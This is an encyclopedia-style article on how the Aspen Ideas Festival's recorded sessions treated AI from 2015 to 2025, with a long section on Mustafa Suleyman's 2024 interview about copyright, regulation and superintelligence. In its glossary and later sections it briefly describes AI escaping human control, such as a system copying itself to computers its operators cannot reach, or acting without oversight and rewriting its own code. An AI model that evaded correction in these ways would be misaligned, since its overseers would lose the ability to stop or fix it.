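# The Aspen Ideas Festival's Recorded Sessions on AI, 2015–2025

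## The festival and its archive

The Aspen Ideas Festival is a week of talks, interviews and panels that the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington, D.C., holds each summer on its campus in Aspen, Colorado. The first festival, in 2005, had about 100 speakers. The programme covers politics, economics, science, health and the arts, and between 2015 and 2025 it also included artificial intelligence. The speakers included executives of AI companies, researchers, public officials and critics of the industry, and anyone can still watch or listen to many of their sessions online. A session is one scheduled event, such as an interview, panel, talk, workshop or roundtable. The festival is separate from the Aspen Security Forum, a national security conference held every year since 2010 (Aspen Public Radio, *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum*, 2026), and from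 Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a business magazine's technology conference.

The Institute is much older than its festival. In 1949 the Chicago businessman Walter Paepcke and his wife, Elizabeth, invited philosophers, writers and musicians to Aspen, then a nearly deserted silver-mining town, to mark the poet Goethe's 200th birthday. Several thousand people came, and the Institute grew out of the meeting that December. For the next 20 years it mainly ran seminars on classic texts, and from the late 1960s it added programmes on public policy. Todd Breyfogle, an adviser at the Institute, tells this history in the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2025), that year's printed guide, and treats the festival as the start of a "larger, more public" kind of programme. Axios' *The 20th Aspen Ideas Festival is a place for "bright minds in dark times"* (2024) also describes the festival as the Institute's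 most public-facing work.

The organisers present Aspen as a town where people foresee new technology. In 2025 they displayed a computer mouse that Steve Jobs had put in a time capsule at a design conference there in 1983, after predicting that people would one day have email in the palms of their hands. The guide's entry on the mouse ends with the claim that "the future is here at Aspen Ideas".

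### How the week runs

The 2025 festival ran from June 25 to July 1. Visitors could go fly fishing at 7 a.m. or do yoga at 8:15. Sessions ran all day in several buildings and tents, and seating was first come, first served. At lunchtime, small groups met authors to discuss their books, sometimes in private homes nearby. Dinner and drinks began at five, another panel or interview followed at 6:30, and most evenings ended with a "nightcap", an informal discussion with speakers over a drink.

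The largest gathering of the week was the Afternoon of Conversation on June 28, which draws more than 2,000 people to a music tent, according to the guide. The 2025 line-up included the artist Jeff Koons, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and the journalists Thomas Friedman, Zanny Minton Beddoes and Fareed Zakaria. The guide names no AI executives, though it also lists unnamed "others". The date probably helps explain the size of the crowd, because the organisers sell the week in two halves, and Aspen Chamber's visitor listing, *Aspen Ideas Festival*, gives June 28 as both the last day of the first half and the first day of the second.

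Organisers group the sessions into themes called tracks. There were seven in 2025, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival Announces Key Themes for 2025*, and twelve in 2018. The Aspen Institute's *An Appetite for Ideas* (2018) reports 450 presenters, 400 sessions and an audience of 3,000 for 2018. Aspen Journalism's *masterminds mull in the mountains* (2024) reports just over 100 sessions in 2024, even including the health festival held in the preceding days. The two session totals were probably counted differently, so they are a poor guide to whether the festival has shrunk.

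Journalists play a large part in choosing and running the programme. The editor Tina Brown curated the 2024 festival, according to The Aspen Times' *Aspen Ideas Festival returns for its 20th year with thought-provoking discussions*. Zakaria was guest curator in 2025, and in the same week he spoke at the Afternoon of Conversation and recorded segments of his television programme on the campus. NBCUniversal News Group was the festival's partner in 2022, according to the Aspen Institute's *How to Participate in the 2022 Aspen Ideas Festival* (2022). It was the partner again in 2024, when the Aspen Institute (2024) announced Lester Holt, Andrew Ross Sorkin and other journalists from the group as moderators. The journalists' role matters for the recordings because moderators ask most of the questions in on-stage interviews.

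### Who attends and who pays

A pass for one half of the 2026 festival cost $5,200, or $4,500 for people who registered by the end of December, according to The Aspen Times' *Early registration discount available for Aspen Ideas*. Aspen Ideas: Health, the medical and public health festival held just before it, cost another $3,000. Visitors cannot buy a pass for each half. The Aspen Ideas registration site lists a $15,000 Patron Pass as the only way to attend both halves and the health festival. That is $1,600 more than the three ordinary passes, which would total $13,400 at full price.

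Patrons' money helps to bring in people who would not otherwise come. According to the 2025 guide, there were over 200 Fellows from 38 US states and 11 other countries. Institute staff, festival advisers and former Fellows had nominated them for their work. The MacArthur Foundation and other donors also contributed. A separate Bezos Family Foundation programme brings 30 high-school students and teachers from the United States and Africa each year. In 2018 the Institute brought in 300 young scholars alongside its audience of 3,000. These sponsored guests are a minority and come through the Institute's own network.

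Companies and foundations also pay. The festival calls them underwriters, and they may present sessions under their own names. The insurer Allstate was an underwriter in 2025 and ran a lounge where visitors could discuss the decline of trust in society. Rebuilding trust in communities was also one of that year's roundtable topics. Allstate may have had no hand in that choice, but a visitor would have met the theme in both the programme and a sponsor's advertising. Ford supplied chauffeured cars, Prudential supplied golf carts, and Wells Fargo hosted an evening. *The Economist*, a media partner, co-presented a track on world affairs called "The Global Contract".

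Area residents have had cheaper ways to attend, varying by year. Passes for 2017 sold out months ahead, but Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Ideas Festival kicks off* (2017) also reported that more than 80 seminars, films and performances were open to the public. In 2022 the Institute sold tickets to individual sessions and a digital pass for remote viewers. Some locals bought day passes in 2024.

### Where the recordings are

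The main archive is the festival's website, where each session has a page with the speakers' names and a short description the organisers wrote to announce it. Many pages also have a recording, and some have a transcript. The Institute also puts videos on its YouTube channel and turns some sessions into episodes of its podcast, *Aspen Ideas to Go*. Public television has copies of sessions from 2015 to 2017. Media partners upload sessions themselves, as NBC News did in 2024, the year Sorkin interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

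Local radio also carries some of the sessions. Aspen Public Radio (2026) announced live and same-day broadcasts of selected sessions from June 23 to July 1, 2026, as a continuing tradition. By then the organisers were also producing live transcripts. In Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Ideas Festival looks at America's past 250 years, and its future* (2026), the festival's executive producer, Anthony Hesselius, described an artist who was using AI to generate a poem from those transcripts and the words of the Declaration of Independence. Live transcripts are useful for searching, but they tend to garble names and technical terms, so quotations are best checked against the recordings.

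The best evidence of how complete the online record is covers 2024. Aspen Journalism reported that most of that year's sessions were available on video, through a free app or on the website. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for the other years. For 2015 to 2017, the public television copies can fill some of the gaps in the Institute's archive. For later years, a searcher depends more on what the Institute and its partners chose to keep online.

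Some session pages have no recording, and the description is often the only record of what took place. It is decent evidence of what the organisers wanted to present, but weak evidence of what anyone said, because they write it beforehand, partly to fill seats, and panels stray from their planned topics. The printed guides have the same limitation because they record only what was planned. The 2025 guide says that the schedule can change and refers readers to the app and website for updates.

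The gaps are unlikely to be random. Roundtables, book lunches and nightcaps are where a visitor can argue with a speaker at close quarters, and they are also the events least likely to have a public recording. If someone at a nightcap asked an AI executive a question the executive could not answer, people outside the room would probably never know. Most of the recordings are of stage sessions, with a moderator in charge and a code of conduct, the Community Agreement, that asks everyone for "mutual respect and dignity".

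Published extracts are another partial source. The Institute's 2018 article prints four paragraphs from a talk about the automated systems that recommend videos and posts, given by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. The extracts include the core of his argument, but no audience questions and no reply from the companies he accused.

Some videos with "Aspen Ideas" in the title are interviews that a sponsor recorded at the festival, not festival sessions. The New York Stock Exchange, which sponsors the festival, sent a presenter to the 2026 event to interview speakers and attendees for its own programme. NYSE's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2026), the page that collects these interviews, includes one with Martin Whittaker, the chief executive of Just Capital, about deploying AI responsibly.

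Searching the archive by keyword also needs care, because the vocabulary of AI changed during the decade. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a search for that name will miss the earlier festivals, even if their speakers discussed the technology behind it. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer correct or stop a capable AI system. Speakers often raise superintelligence and loss of control together, but a system might escape correction without being superintelligent, for instance by copying itself to computers that its operators cannot reach.

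### The criticism of 2026

In July 2026 Aspen Public Radio's *Do locals matter?* (2026) reported on the festival's relations with its neighbours, including criticism of its choice of programme and its accessibility. The accompanying photograph shows Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, in conversation with Zakaria on June 30. The caption gives the date as July 30, four weeks after the festival had closed. In the interview Fink was enthusiastic about AI's contribution to the US economy.

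Such complaints were already familiar. Axios' *Aspen postcard* (2023), a mocking dispatch from the campus, noted that wealthy donors had sponsored even the urinals, and that people sipped juice flown in from Los Angeles at a discussion of unequal nutrition. At the 2024 festival, according to Aspen Journalism, one journalist summed up the day as "hot air rising". Someone else suggested moving the free skin-cancer checks from the campus to downtown Basalt, a smaller town down the valley.

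Hesselius had given the organisers' view of the festival's purpose in the radio interview, which the station published on June 25, before the criticism appeared. He said the ethos was "to bring together disparate opinions" on religion, the economy and politics, so that people could hear each other out. Asked what the festival would do for Colorado's 150th anniversary, he spoke of a closing party at an old silver mine, Colorado farms and products, and the work of Colorado artists. These plans give local people a real role as suppliers and performers, but the critics' complaint was about who gets in and what the sessions are about. The Aspen Times' *Aspen Ideas Festival community summer schedule announced* (2026) describes a free lecture series that the organisers put on for residents, though this is not the same as admission to a session with Fink.

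The dispute matters for the AI sessions because an audience shapes a conversation even when it says little. Someone who has paid $5,200 for half a week is more likely than most Americans to own shares in the companies on stage, and less likely to be worried about losing a job in a call centre. Such an audience would probably ask more about growth and investment and less about wages or rent. This is an inference from the prices. Against it, the moderators are professional journalists, the Fellows come from all over the country, and the organisers have given the stage to harsh critics of the industry such as Harris. Even so, the questions on the recordings are a poor sample of what the public wanted to know about AI. People listening on the radio in Basalt could not ask a speaker who praised AI's effect on the economy how much of the gain would reach them.

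## What the programmes show about AI, 2015–2025

Session titles, tracks and descriptions show which questions about AI the festival's organisers thought were worth asking, and these changed several times. In 2015 they gave an hour to a mathematician who asked how much of reality numbers can represent. In 2017 they held sessions on unemployment, biased software and armed robots. AI then nearly disappeared from the programme for a few summers. In 2023, at the first festival after the release of ChatGPT, AI had its own track. By 2025 every full day of the festival had an AI session.

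The table counts sessions with AI in the title or as a main subject of the description. The 2025 count uses the printed agenda, which covers the whole week. The counts for all other years are minimums because they come from archive pages, broadcasters' listings and press releases. In years marked "None found", speakers may still have discussed AI under another heading.

| Year | AI sessions found | Main worry or promise |
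|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | People accepting a machine's imitation of friendship; the limits of algorithms |
| 2016 | None found | – |
| 2017 | 7 or 8 | Jobs, inequality, biased software and weapons; what AI will never do |
| 2018 | 1, plus a track on staying human in a high-tech world | Automated systems that capture people's attention |
| 2019 | 1 | Machines that behave unpredictably and do not share human goals |
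| 2020 | 1 (online) | Help against Covid-19, in tension with privacy |
| 2021 | None found | – |
| 2022 | None found | – |
| 2023 | At least 5, most in a track called "The Edge of Intelligence" | Missing regulation, fake images, jobs, possible catastrophe |
| 2024 | About 7, most of them dated by inference | Trust in the news; better health care |
| 2025 | 12 | Childhood, schools, creativity, health care and the economy |

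### 2015 to 2017

The mathematician Edward Frenkel spoke on June 30, 2015. PBS's description of *I am or AI am?* (2015) refers to recent controversy about AI and presents the talk as the perspective "of a mathematician, and a human". In an Aspen Institute lecture the same week, Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed what happens to people who talk to machines. The organisers' description, on PBS SoCal's page for *The Robotic Moment*, begins with the claim that "machines have no friendship to offer" and adds that robots are not ready to be our companions, but that "we are willing to be theirs". This was seven years before ChatGPT, and the worry was more about people's loneliness than about what machines could do.

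Frenkel and Turkle were exceptions in the 2015 programme. On its page for the same recording, *I am or AI am?* (2015), the Kentucky public broadcaster KET lists 64 numbered recordings from that year, including some from the health festival. Only Frenkel's has AI in the title. The numbers run up to 73, so even this unusually full list is missing nine.

No AI session from the 2016 festival has turned up. The Aspen Institute's *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced that a separate group would first meet on August 1, about a month after the festival's usual week, to discuss the social, ethical and regulatory issues that AI raised. The organisers may have left the topic to that meeting, or the festival's own AI sessions may be missing from the archive.

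The number of sessions on AI jumped to seven or eight in 2017. The description of the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* says algorithms had upended work, war and dating, among other things, and asks whether AI would steal jobs and worsen inequality or create new work. The festival's *When Robots Take Our Jobs* (2017) asks more bluntly, "what the hell are we going to do?" The text for PBS SoCal's *Are We Sure We Want to Let Robots Kill?* describes armed forces adopting AI "at an alarming rate". In the festival's *Deep Dive* (2017), a long session on machines and morality, nine speakers were to discuss whose values programmers build into software and what happens "when we don't know what computers are thinking".

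Other sessions that year were calmer. In *The Future of Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), the MIT researcher Kate Darling was to explain why people fear some robots and feel for others. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), whose full title ends "Now, Next, and Never Gonna Happen", was to cover the technology's fundamental limitations. Its description treats machines' ability to handle ordinary language as "yesterday's news", which now looks premature.

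The range of opinion is narrower than the number of sessions suggests, because the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Darling each appeared in two of them. The archive also lists some speakers under jobs they took later. It describes James Manyika, who was on the jobs panel, as a senior vice president of Google, but he did not join Google until 2022, after the panel.

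### The session that began with doomsday

The description of *Future Intelligence* (2017) opens with "Bill Gates portends doomsday is coming". Its second line says Stephen Hawking advises people to prepare for "our robot overlords". The page is labelled "2017 Festival", and the use of the present tense for Hawking supports that date. The Aspen Institute changed the wording to "the late Stephen Hawking" for a podcast version, which must therefore have been written after his death in March 2018.

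The surrounding material on the page is misleading about the date because it includes teasers for other sessions. One is about two billion people voting "this year", which suggests 2024.

The description also shows how much an advertisement can differ from its subject, since the organisers used the threat to humanity mostly to attract an audience. Gates was answering questions on Reddit in January 2015 when a user asked how serious a threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reported that he had "reservations" about AI, which is milder than predicting doomsday. After the two alarming sentences, the organisers asked whether the future might be "more complicated than that" and moved on to AI's promise. A Bloomberg Television journalist moderated the panel of O'Reilly, Marcus and Michael Chui, which, according to the podcast summary,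 discussed AI's effects on daily life and business.

The podcast may also explain why the table has "7 or 8" for 2017. Its text adds questions about transforming industry and disrupting business, which closely resemble the title of PBS SoCal's *How AI Will Shake Up Business — and Society*. These could be two panels or one panel under two names.

### 2018 to 2022

The Aspen Institute described one of the 2018 tracks as "staying human in a high-tech world". The phrase does not mention AI, and suggests that technology in general was making people less human. The only talk from that year mainly about AI is Tristan Harris's, on recommendation systems. The Institute introduced it by stating that "automation is an existential threat to humans". In writing about AI risk, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or something comparable, but Harris's subject was attention, addiction and radicalisation.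 A search of the archive for the word may therefore return talks about other kinds of harm.

The clearest early warning about loss of control is in the description of the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Thinking Machines and the Future of Humanity* (2019), a session with Amy Webb, head of the Future Today Institute, a forecasting firm. The organisers wrote that AI would "by design, begin to behave unpredictably", and that large companies might be building systems that do not share people's "motivations, desires, or hopes". They asked whether it was too late to change course. The highlights on the same page are instead about competition between the United States and China, facial recognition, shopping trolleys that measure a customer's pulse, and the lack of diversity among AI developers. The description and the highlights could both be fair to parts of the talk, but only the recording would show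 how much time each part took.

In 2020 the festival moved online because of the pandemic. Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival 2020* (2020) lists AI's role in the Covid-19 crisis among the three subjects of the second day, June 29, when the editor of *Wired* interviewed the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The session description covers AI in health care, faster automation and the conflict between personal privacy and public health. Unusually, it also reports Lee's verdict on AI's performance, so someone must have written or revised it after the conversation.

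The record contains no AI sessions for 2021 or 2022. The 2021 festival was online and free, with the theme "American Futures", and Aspen Institute's *2021 Aspen Ideas Festival* (2021) lists democracy, science, inequality and America's place in the world as its issues. The festival's published selection of talks, Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival 2021* (2021), mentions blockchain, schools and the search for viruses. The 2022 themes were Heat, Power, Connection, Trust, Money and Beauty, according to the Aspen Institute. The closest to an AI session that year was the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Move Fast and Fix Things* (2022), which blamed algorithms and the business models behind them for polarisation and misinformation on social media.

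Researchers were making rapid progress in these years. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020, the same month as the online festival. The organisers followed the news more than the research, and they say the festival's themes change each year partly "in response to the news of the world".

### 2023 and 2024

The change in 2023 came between November 2022 and May 2023. Aspen Institute's *Passes for the 2023 Aspen Ideas Festival Go On Sale* (2022), published on November 18, twelve days before ChatGPT was released, lists eight themes and includes AI in "The Edge of What We Know", alongside space and the deep sea. By May 1, when Aspen Institute published *Aspen Ideas Festival Announces Initial 2023 Speaker Lineup* (2023), the organisers had replaced that theme with "The Edge of Intelligence" and kept most of the others with small changes of wording. Amazon,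 Google, IBM and Meta, which all develop AI, were among the underwriters.

On the festival's website, the organisers compared AI to social media, which had brought both good and bad consequences, and said the track would consider how to "proceed with caution". They also offered a workshop on getting ChatGPT to do your work for you. Their reading list had 15 items, nearly all from newspapers, magazines and podcasts. One exception was "The A.I. Dilemma", from Harris's Center for Humane Technology.

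The organisers also published five questions. Two were about possible benefits, one was about jobs, and another was about companies introducing AI "without government regulations in place". In the remaining one, the organisers noted that some people were speculating that AI could end humanity, and asked, "Could it?" No earlier festival text raises extinction so directly without making it a joke about robots.

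*Aspen Ideas Festival Releases 2023 Agenda* (Aspen Institute, 2023) gives AI a prominent place, listing "living with AI" as one of six "Wicked Problem" topics for the morning meetings of all attendees, alongside topics such as guns, immigration and China. A panel with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was to discuss regulation and "potentially catastrophic societal risks". Other sessions dealt with more immediate problems. The Aspen Institute held a sold-out session at a venue in town on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos. Its title referred to a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer jacket.

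The descriptions that year often used the word "guardrails". Several of them appear on the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Technology* page, where the organisers write of a genie that has left its bottle and a society that is "flying blind". These metaphors imply that AI is already loose and that the remaining job is to limit the damage, which leaves little room for the idea of not building a system at all. The page mixes sessions with podcast episodes and collections of talks, without dates, which makes counting difficult.

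The record for 2024 is thinner than the number of recordings suggests. Tina Brown's theme was "bright minds in dark times", according to Axios' *The 20th Aspen Ideas Festival* (2024), and the speakers included Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Apart from their interviews, the best evidence is the teasers on the page for the 2017 doomsday session. Five that mention AI are probably from 2024, and they cover health care, advertising, inclusion, AI-generated content in the news, and a conversation with officials from Meta. Most are optimistic, and the one about inclusion describes a future of "vibrant, inclusive communities".

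### 2025 in detail

The printed guide to the 2025 Aspen Ideas Festival has 13 listings with "AI" in the title. One is a repeat of an art workshop, so there are 12 different sessions.

| Subject | Sessions | Underwriter presenting |
|---|---|---|
| Health | "Intelligence at the Edge" | Mount Sinai |
| School | "On Teachers' Terms — AI in the Classroom" | Walton Family Foundation |
| Children | "Raising Humans in an AI World" | – |
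| Art | "AI Creation Studio" (workshop, held twice); "The Art-ificial Mind" | – |
| Economy and world affairs | "Hardwired for Change"; "From the Age of Globalization to the Age of AI" | – |
| Character and self-improvement | "AI and the Human Spirit"; "Can AI Make You a Better You?" | – |
| General | "This Is Not a Drill: AI in Action"; "Demystifying AI: Facts vs. Fiction" (roundtable); a lunch about Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* | – |

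A search for "AI" misses "Will Nuclear Power Your ChatGPT Questions?", a session with Governor Brian Kemp of Georgia that would add energy as an eighth subject. It also misses "When Global Tech Meets Local Regulation" and "The Future of Warfare", where AI very likely came up.

Twelve of the 13 listings belong to a track, out of about 120 in the whole agenda, so roughly one in ten had a title about AI. Seven of the twelve were in "Breakthroughs", the science and technology track. None was in "The Just Society", which covered courts, elections, journalism and most of the education sessions. In 2023 the organisers put the lack of regulation first among their questions, but by 2025 they presented AI mainly as a matter of invention, work and personal life.

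Counting sessions gives very different events equal weight. "AI and the Human Spirit", with Crawford and the author Brené Brown, was one of only five morning assemblies for all attendees, so it probably reached far more people than the roundtable or the book lunch. Two sessions had underwriters. Mount Sinai, a hospital group, presented one with a subtitle about "reimagining and propelling" health care with AI, so it had an obvious interest in a favourable account. The title of the Walton Family Foundation's session stresses teachers' control, and two technology journalists, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, moderated it.

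No title in the guide mentions superintelligence or loss of control. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the agenda lists only titles and speakers. The 2019 warning about unpredictable machines appeared in a session description, and the 2023 question about the end of humanity appeared on a planning page. If the organisers had written something similar for "This Is Not a Drill", the guide would not show it.

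The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are also absent from the agenda, only a year after Altman's appearance. The technology executives who were there included Bill Ready of Pinterest and Justin McLeod of the dating app Hinge, for a session about technology and real-life connection. The organisers may have wanted a break from the AI labs, or the labs' leaders may have declined, but it is unclear from the guide which is true.

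The 2026 theme was "Declarations of Independence — Past, Present, and Future", for the country's 250th anniversary. Hesselius, the executive producer, told Aspen Public Radio beforehand that the festival's conversations would cover AI "in all of its forms and facets".

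## Interviews with company leaders

On June 25, 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin of the business channel CNBC interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, on stage. Suleyman's answer about whether AI companies had stolen the material they train on drew angry coverage as far away as South Africa. He also talked about regulation, China, schools and his trust in OpenAI's Sam Altman.

In Aspen Ideas Festival's *AI Super Thinker* (2024), the organisers introduced Suleyman as "one of the architects of artificial intelligence". NBC News, the media partner, put the video online, and a 47-minute podcast version, *AI Superthinker* (2024), followed on August 22. The organisers left the copyright row, by then eight weeks old, out of the show notes, where they called Suleyman "a level-headed advocate for the technology's future".

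Suleyman had been CEO of Microsoft AI for three months. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI. Microsoft hired him and many of Inflection's staff in March 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $650 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024). When Sorkin interviewed him, Suleyman was in charge of selling a technology whose dangers he had warned the public about in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023).

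### Progress, regulation and friction

Suleyman compared AI to a baseball game in its early stages, according to *CEO of Microsoft AI speaks about the future of artificial intelligence* (2024), an unsigned blog summary of the video. He reportedly said that AI able to do any task a human can was possible in theory but not imminent. The summary is a weak source because it contains no direct quotes.

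His boldest forecast is better documented. He said that "in 15 or 20 years' time" we would be producing new scientific and cultural knowledge "at almost zero marginal cost", available to everybody. Axios' *New AI hype alert* (2024) called this a sign of "tech-bubble thinking" and objected that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. The objection is partly wrong, because marginal cost is the cost of producing one more item, which excludes the cost of building the factory but includes the chips and electricity needed for each answer. Axios also called discovery "a uniquely human endeavor", which has dated badly, since AI systems now produce original results in mathematics.

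Sorkin asked about a letter from earlier that month in which former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough. Suleyman called the argument a "healthy dialogue". "I don't fear regulation", he said, suggesting that this might be because he was "a Brit with European tendencies". According to the blog summary, he cited the car as a technology that regulation had made safer. He also said that "friction is going to be our friend here" and that if the debate slowed AI development by six to 18 months, or longer, it would be "time well spent".

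Mustafa Suleyman was willing to accept a delay that public debate might cause, but he did not offer to delay anything at Microsoft. TechCrunch's report of the interview, *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman*, took his remarks to mean that he wanted a slower pace, which is a stronger claim than the quotations support.

### The race and OpenAI

Sorkin used the metaphor of a bicycle race to ask what Microsoft would do once its AI business depended less on OpenAI. Suleyman rejected the metaphor, saying that there was no finish line and that "we have to stop framing everything as a ferocious race", but then said that Microsoft had "ferocious competition" with OpenAI. The two statements are compatible, since companies can compete without a finish line, but he had not answered the question about Microsoft's plans.

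He made a similar argument about China. He said that if Americans assumed a new Cold War, it would become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because each side would react to the other's fear. In his view, the United States should look for ways to cooperate while recognising that the two countries had different values. He also said that China was spreading its technology around the world and that "we should really pay close attention".

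Suleyman stressed that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft: "We don't own or control them." Microsoft had invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, partly as computing credits, and it built OpenAI's models into its own products. As TechCrunch pointed out, investors and business customers liked the closeness, but European regulators had taken until that April to accept that the investment was not a takeover. Suleyman therefore had reasons to describe the two companies as both close partners and separate businesses, regardless of how they worked together day to day.

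Suleyman was warmest about Altman, whom he said he loved "dearly". On Altman's support for regulation, he said, "He is not cynical, he is sincere." Hetzner (2024) reported that the Hollywood mogul Ari Emanuel, speaking at the festival the same week, did not think Altman could be trusted with AI. Suleyman knew more about OpenAI than most people, because he had competed with it for years and, according to press reports, was examining its code for Microsoft. But he also depended on it commercially. He was still praising Altman in December 2025, when he called him "courageous" (Fortune, 2025), though courage has little to do with safety.

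The reports by TechCrunch, Axios and The Verge quote nothing from Suleyman about AI that improves itself or escapes human control. The closest remarks are in the blog summary, which reports him saying that safety would be crucial as AI became more capable and that the world needed a new form of global governance. He may have said more in the recording, but reporters found his views on Altman and copyright more newsworthy, although less than a year earlier he had said there was a real chance of an existential threat within a decade.

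### The copyright answer

HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Chief Says It’s OK To Scrape And Steal Content* prints the copyright exchange word for word. Sorkin mentioned reports that OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos and trained its models on the transcripts. He asked who should own and profit from such material, and whether AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP" (intellectual property).

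Suleyman called this "a very fair argument". He then said that under a "social contract" dating from the 1990s, content on the open web counted as fair use. "Anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it," he said, calling it "freeware, if you like". He said sites whose owners had explicitly told others not to scrape or crawl them except to index them for search were in "a separate category", and that this was "a gray area" that would work its way through the courts.

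Sorkin pressed Suleyman on what "gray area" meant. "Some people have taken that information," Suleyman replied, and added, "I don't know who hasn't." He came close to admitting that the whole industry had ignored publishers' instructions, though he did not say what Microsoft itself had done. He thought it was right for the matter to go to court.

Sorkin never asked what the "social contract" consisted of, as Heise's German report *Head of Microsoft AI considers content on the internet to be "freeware"* points out. The report places the remark at 14:30 in the NBC video. The question might have been awkward to answer, because a photographer who put pictures online in 1998 could hardly have agreed to let companies train image generators on them.

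The exchange is good evidence of the position Suleyman was prepared to defend in front of an audience, but it provides little evidence of how Microsoft collected its data. *The New York Times* and eight other newspapers were already suing Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their articles, which gave him a strong reason to talk about what "some people" had taken. Unlike an interviewer, lawyers in those cases can demand documents.

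Some of the coverage was careless. SiliconANGLE wrote that Suleyman had answered the question about theft "in the negative", though he began by calling it a fair argument. The South African technology site htxt reported that he said using protected content "wasn't right", but he had said it was right for the courts to decide. Htxt also complained that he was vague about what children should learn if machines do the work, and noted that he conceded power in the industry was concentrated.

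### The legal objection and the courts

Hollister (2024) made the main legal objection in *Microsoft's AI boss thinks it's perfectly okay to steal content*, an article in The Verge. In the United States, copyright protects a work from the moment someone creates it, and the owner keeps that protection after publishing it online. Fair use is a legal defence, not a custom, and a court decides whether it applies by weighing what someone copied, why, how much, and whether the copying harms the owner's market. "Freeware" does not fit either, since it normally means software that its owner has chosen to give away.

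Hollister also argued that the web's social contract was robots.txt, not the one Suleyman had described. Site owners have used this text file since the 1990s to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. It has no legal force in itself, and OpenAI was reportedly among the companies ignoring it.

Suleyman's view has some support. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada found that an author had in effect given Google permission to store copies of his pages, because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. Custom can therefore matter in copyright law. But the case concerned a search engine that kept copies of pages and helped people find them, and the ruling falls far short of a general right to copy and reproduce anything on the open web.

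US judges began to rule on AI training in 2025:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025) | Not fair use. Ross had copied a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing search tool, which was not generative AI. |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) | Training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. |
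| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) | Fair use, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. |

These cases supported Suleyman's conclusion more than his reasoning. Two judges accepted that training could be fair use, but they based this on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, much as Hollister had said a court would. Neither treated the books as free for anyone to reproduce. The cases concerned books and legal summaries, so they did not decide what companies may do with ordinary web pages, with or without a robots.txt file. No federal appeals court had settled the question by the end of 2025, and later rulings may have changed that.

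### How Suleyman's position changed

In 2023 Suleyman said he was not trying to build superintelligence. By late 2025 he was pursuing it for Microsoft.

The earlier statement comes from an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, in the week *The Coming Wave* came out. Suleyman was still running Inflection. He distinguished misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from autonomy, where a system acts against human efforts to control it. He considered misuse the immediate problem and put autonomy about a decade away, though he said he meant "medium term" rather than exactly ten years. He saw no evidence yet that developers needed to slow down.

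He also named two warning signs that might bring the danger closer. One was a system designed to set its own goals and act without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code or retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither and was "not trying to build a superintelligence."

Wiblin also asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Suleyman thought the models of 2023 were safe to release, but he feared that later ones would give individuals the power of states. He admitted to "a total conflict of interest", since he had raised a great deal of money for a company that kept its own models private. He was similarly frank about his failed attempts to give outsiders some oversight of AI at Google: "Naturally, power doesn't want that." None of his published quotations from Aspen is as critical of a company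 he worked for. Wiblin had an hour and an audience that already knew the arguments about AI risk, which probably helped.

At Aspen, Suleyman was more open to delay than he had been with Wiblin, but he was also speaking for a much larger company. A later agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue superintelligence itself, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned*. That answered much of Sorkin's question about Microsoft's future after OpenAI. Suleyman called his goal "humanist superintelligence" and told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that could "run away from us".

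His timelines shortened in 2026. In June he told The Verge that superintelligence was near, in an interview republished as *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. In December he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). That leaves much less time to prepare for the loss of control, a separate event that he had placed a decade away in 2023. He withdrew an earlier claim about white-collar work, however, and said that AI would take over mundane tasks without replacing those workers in the next 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*).

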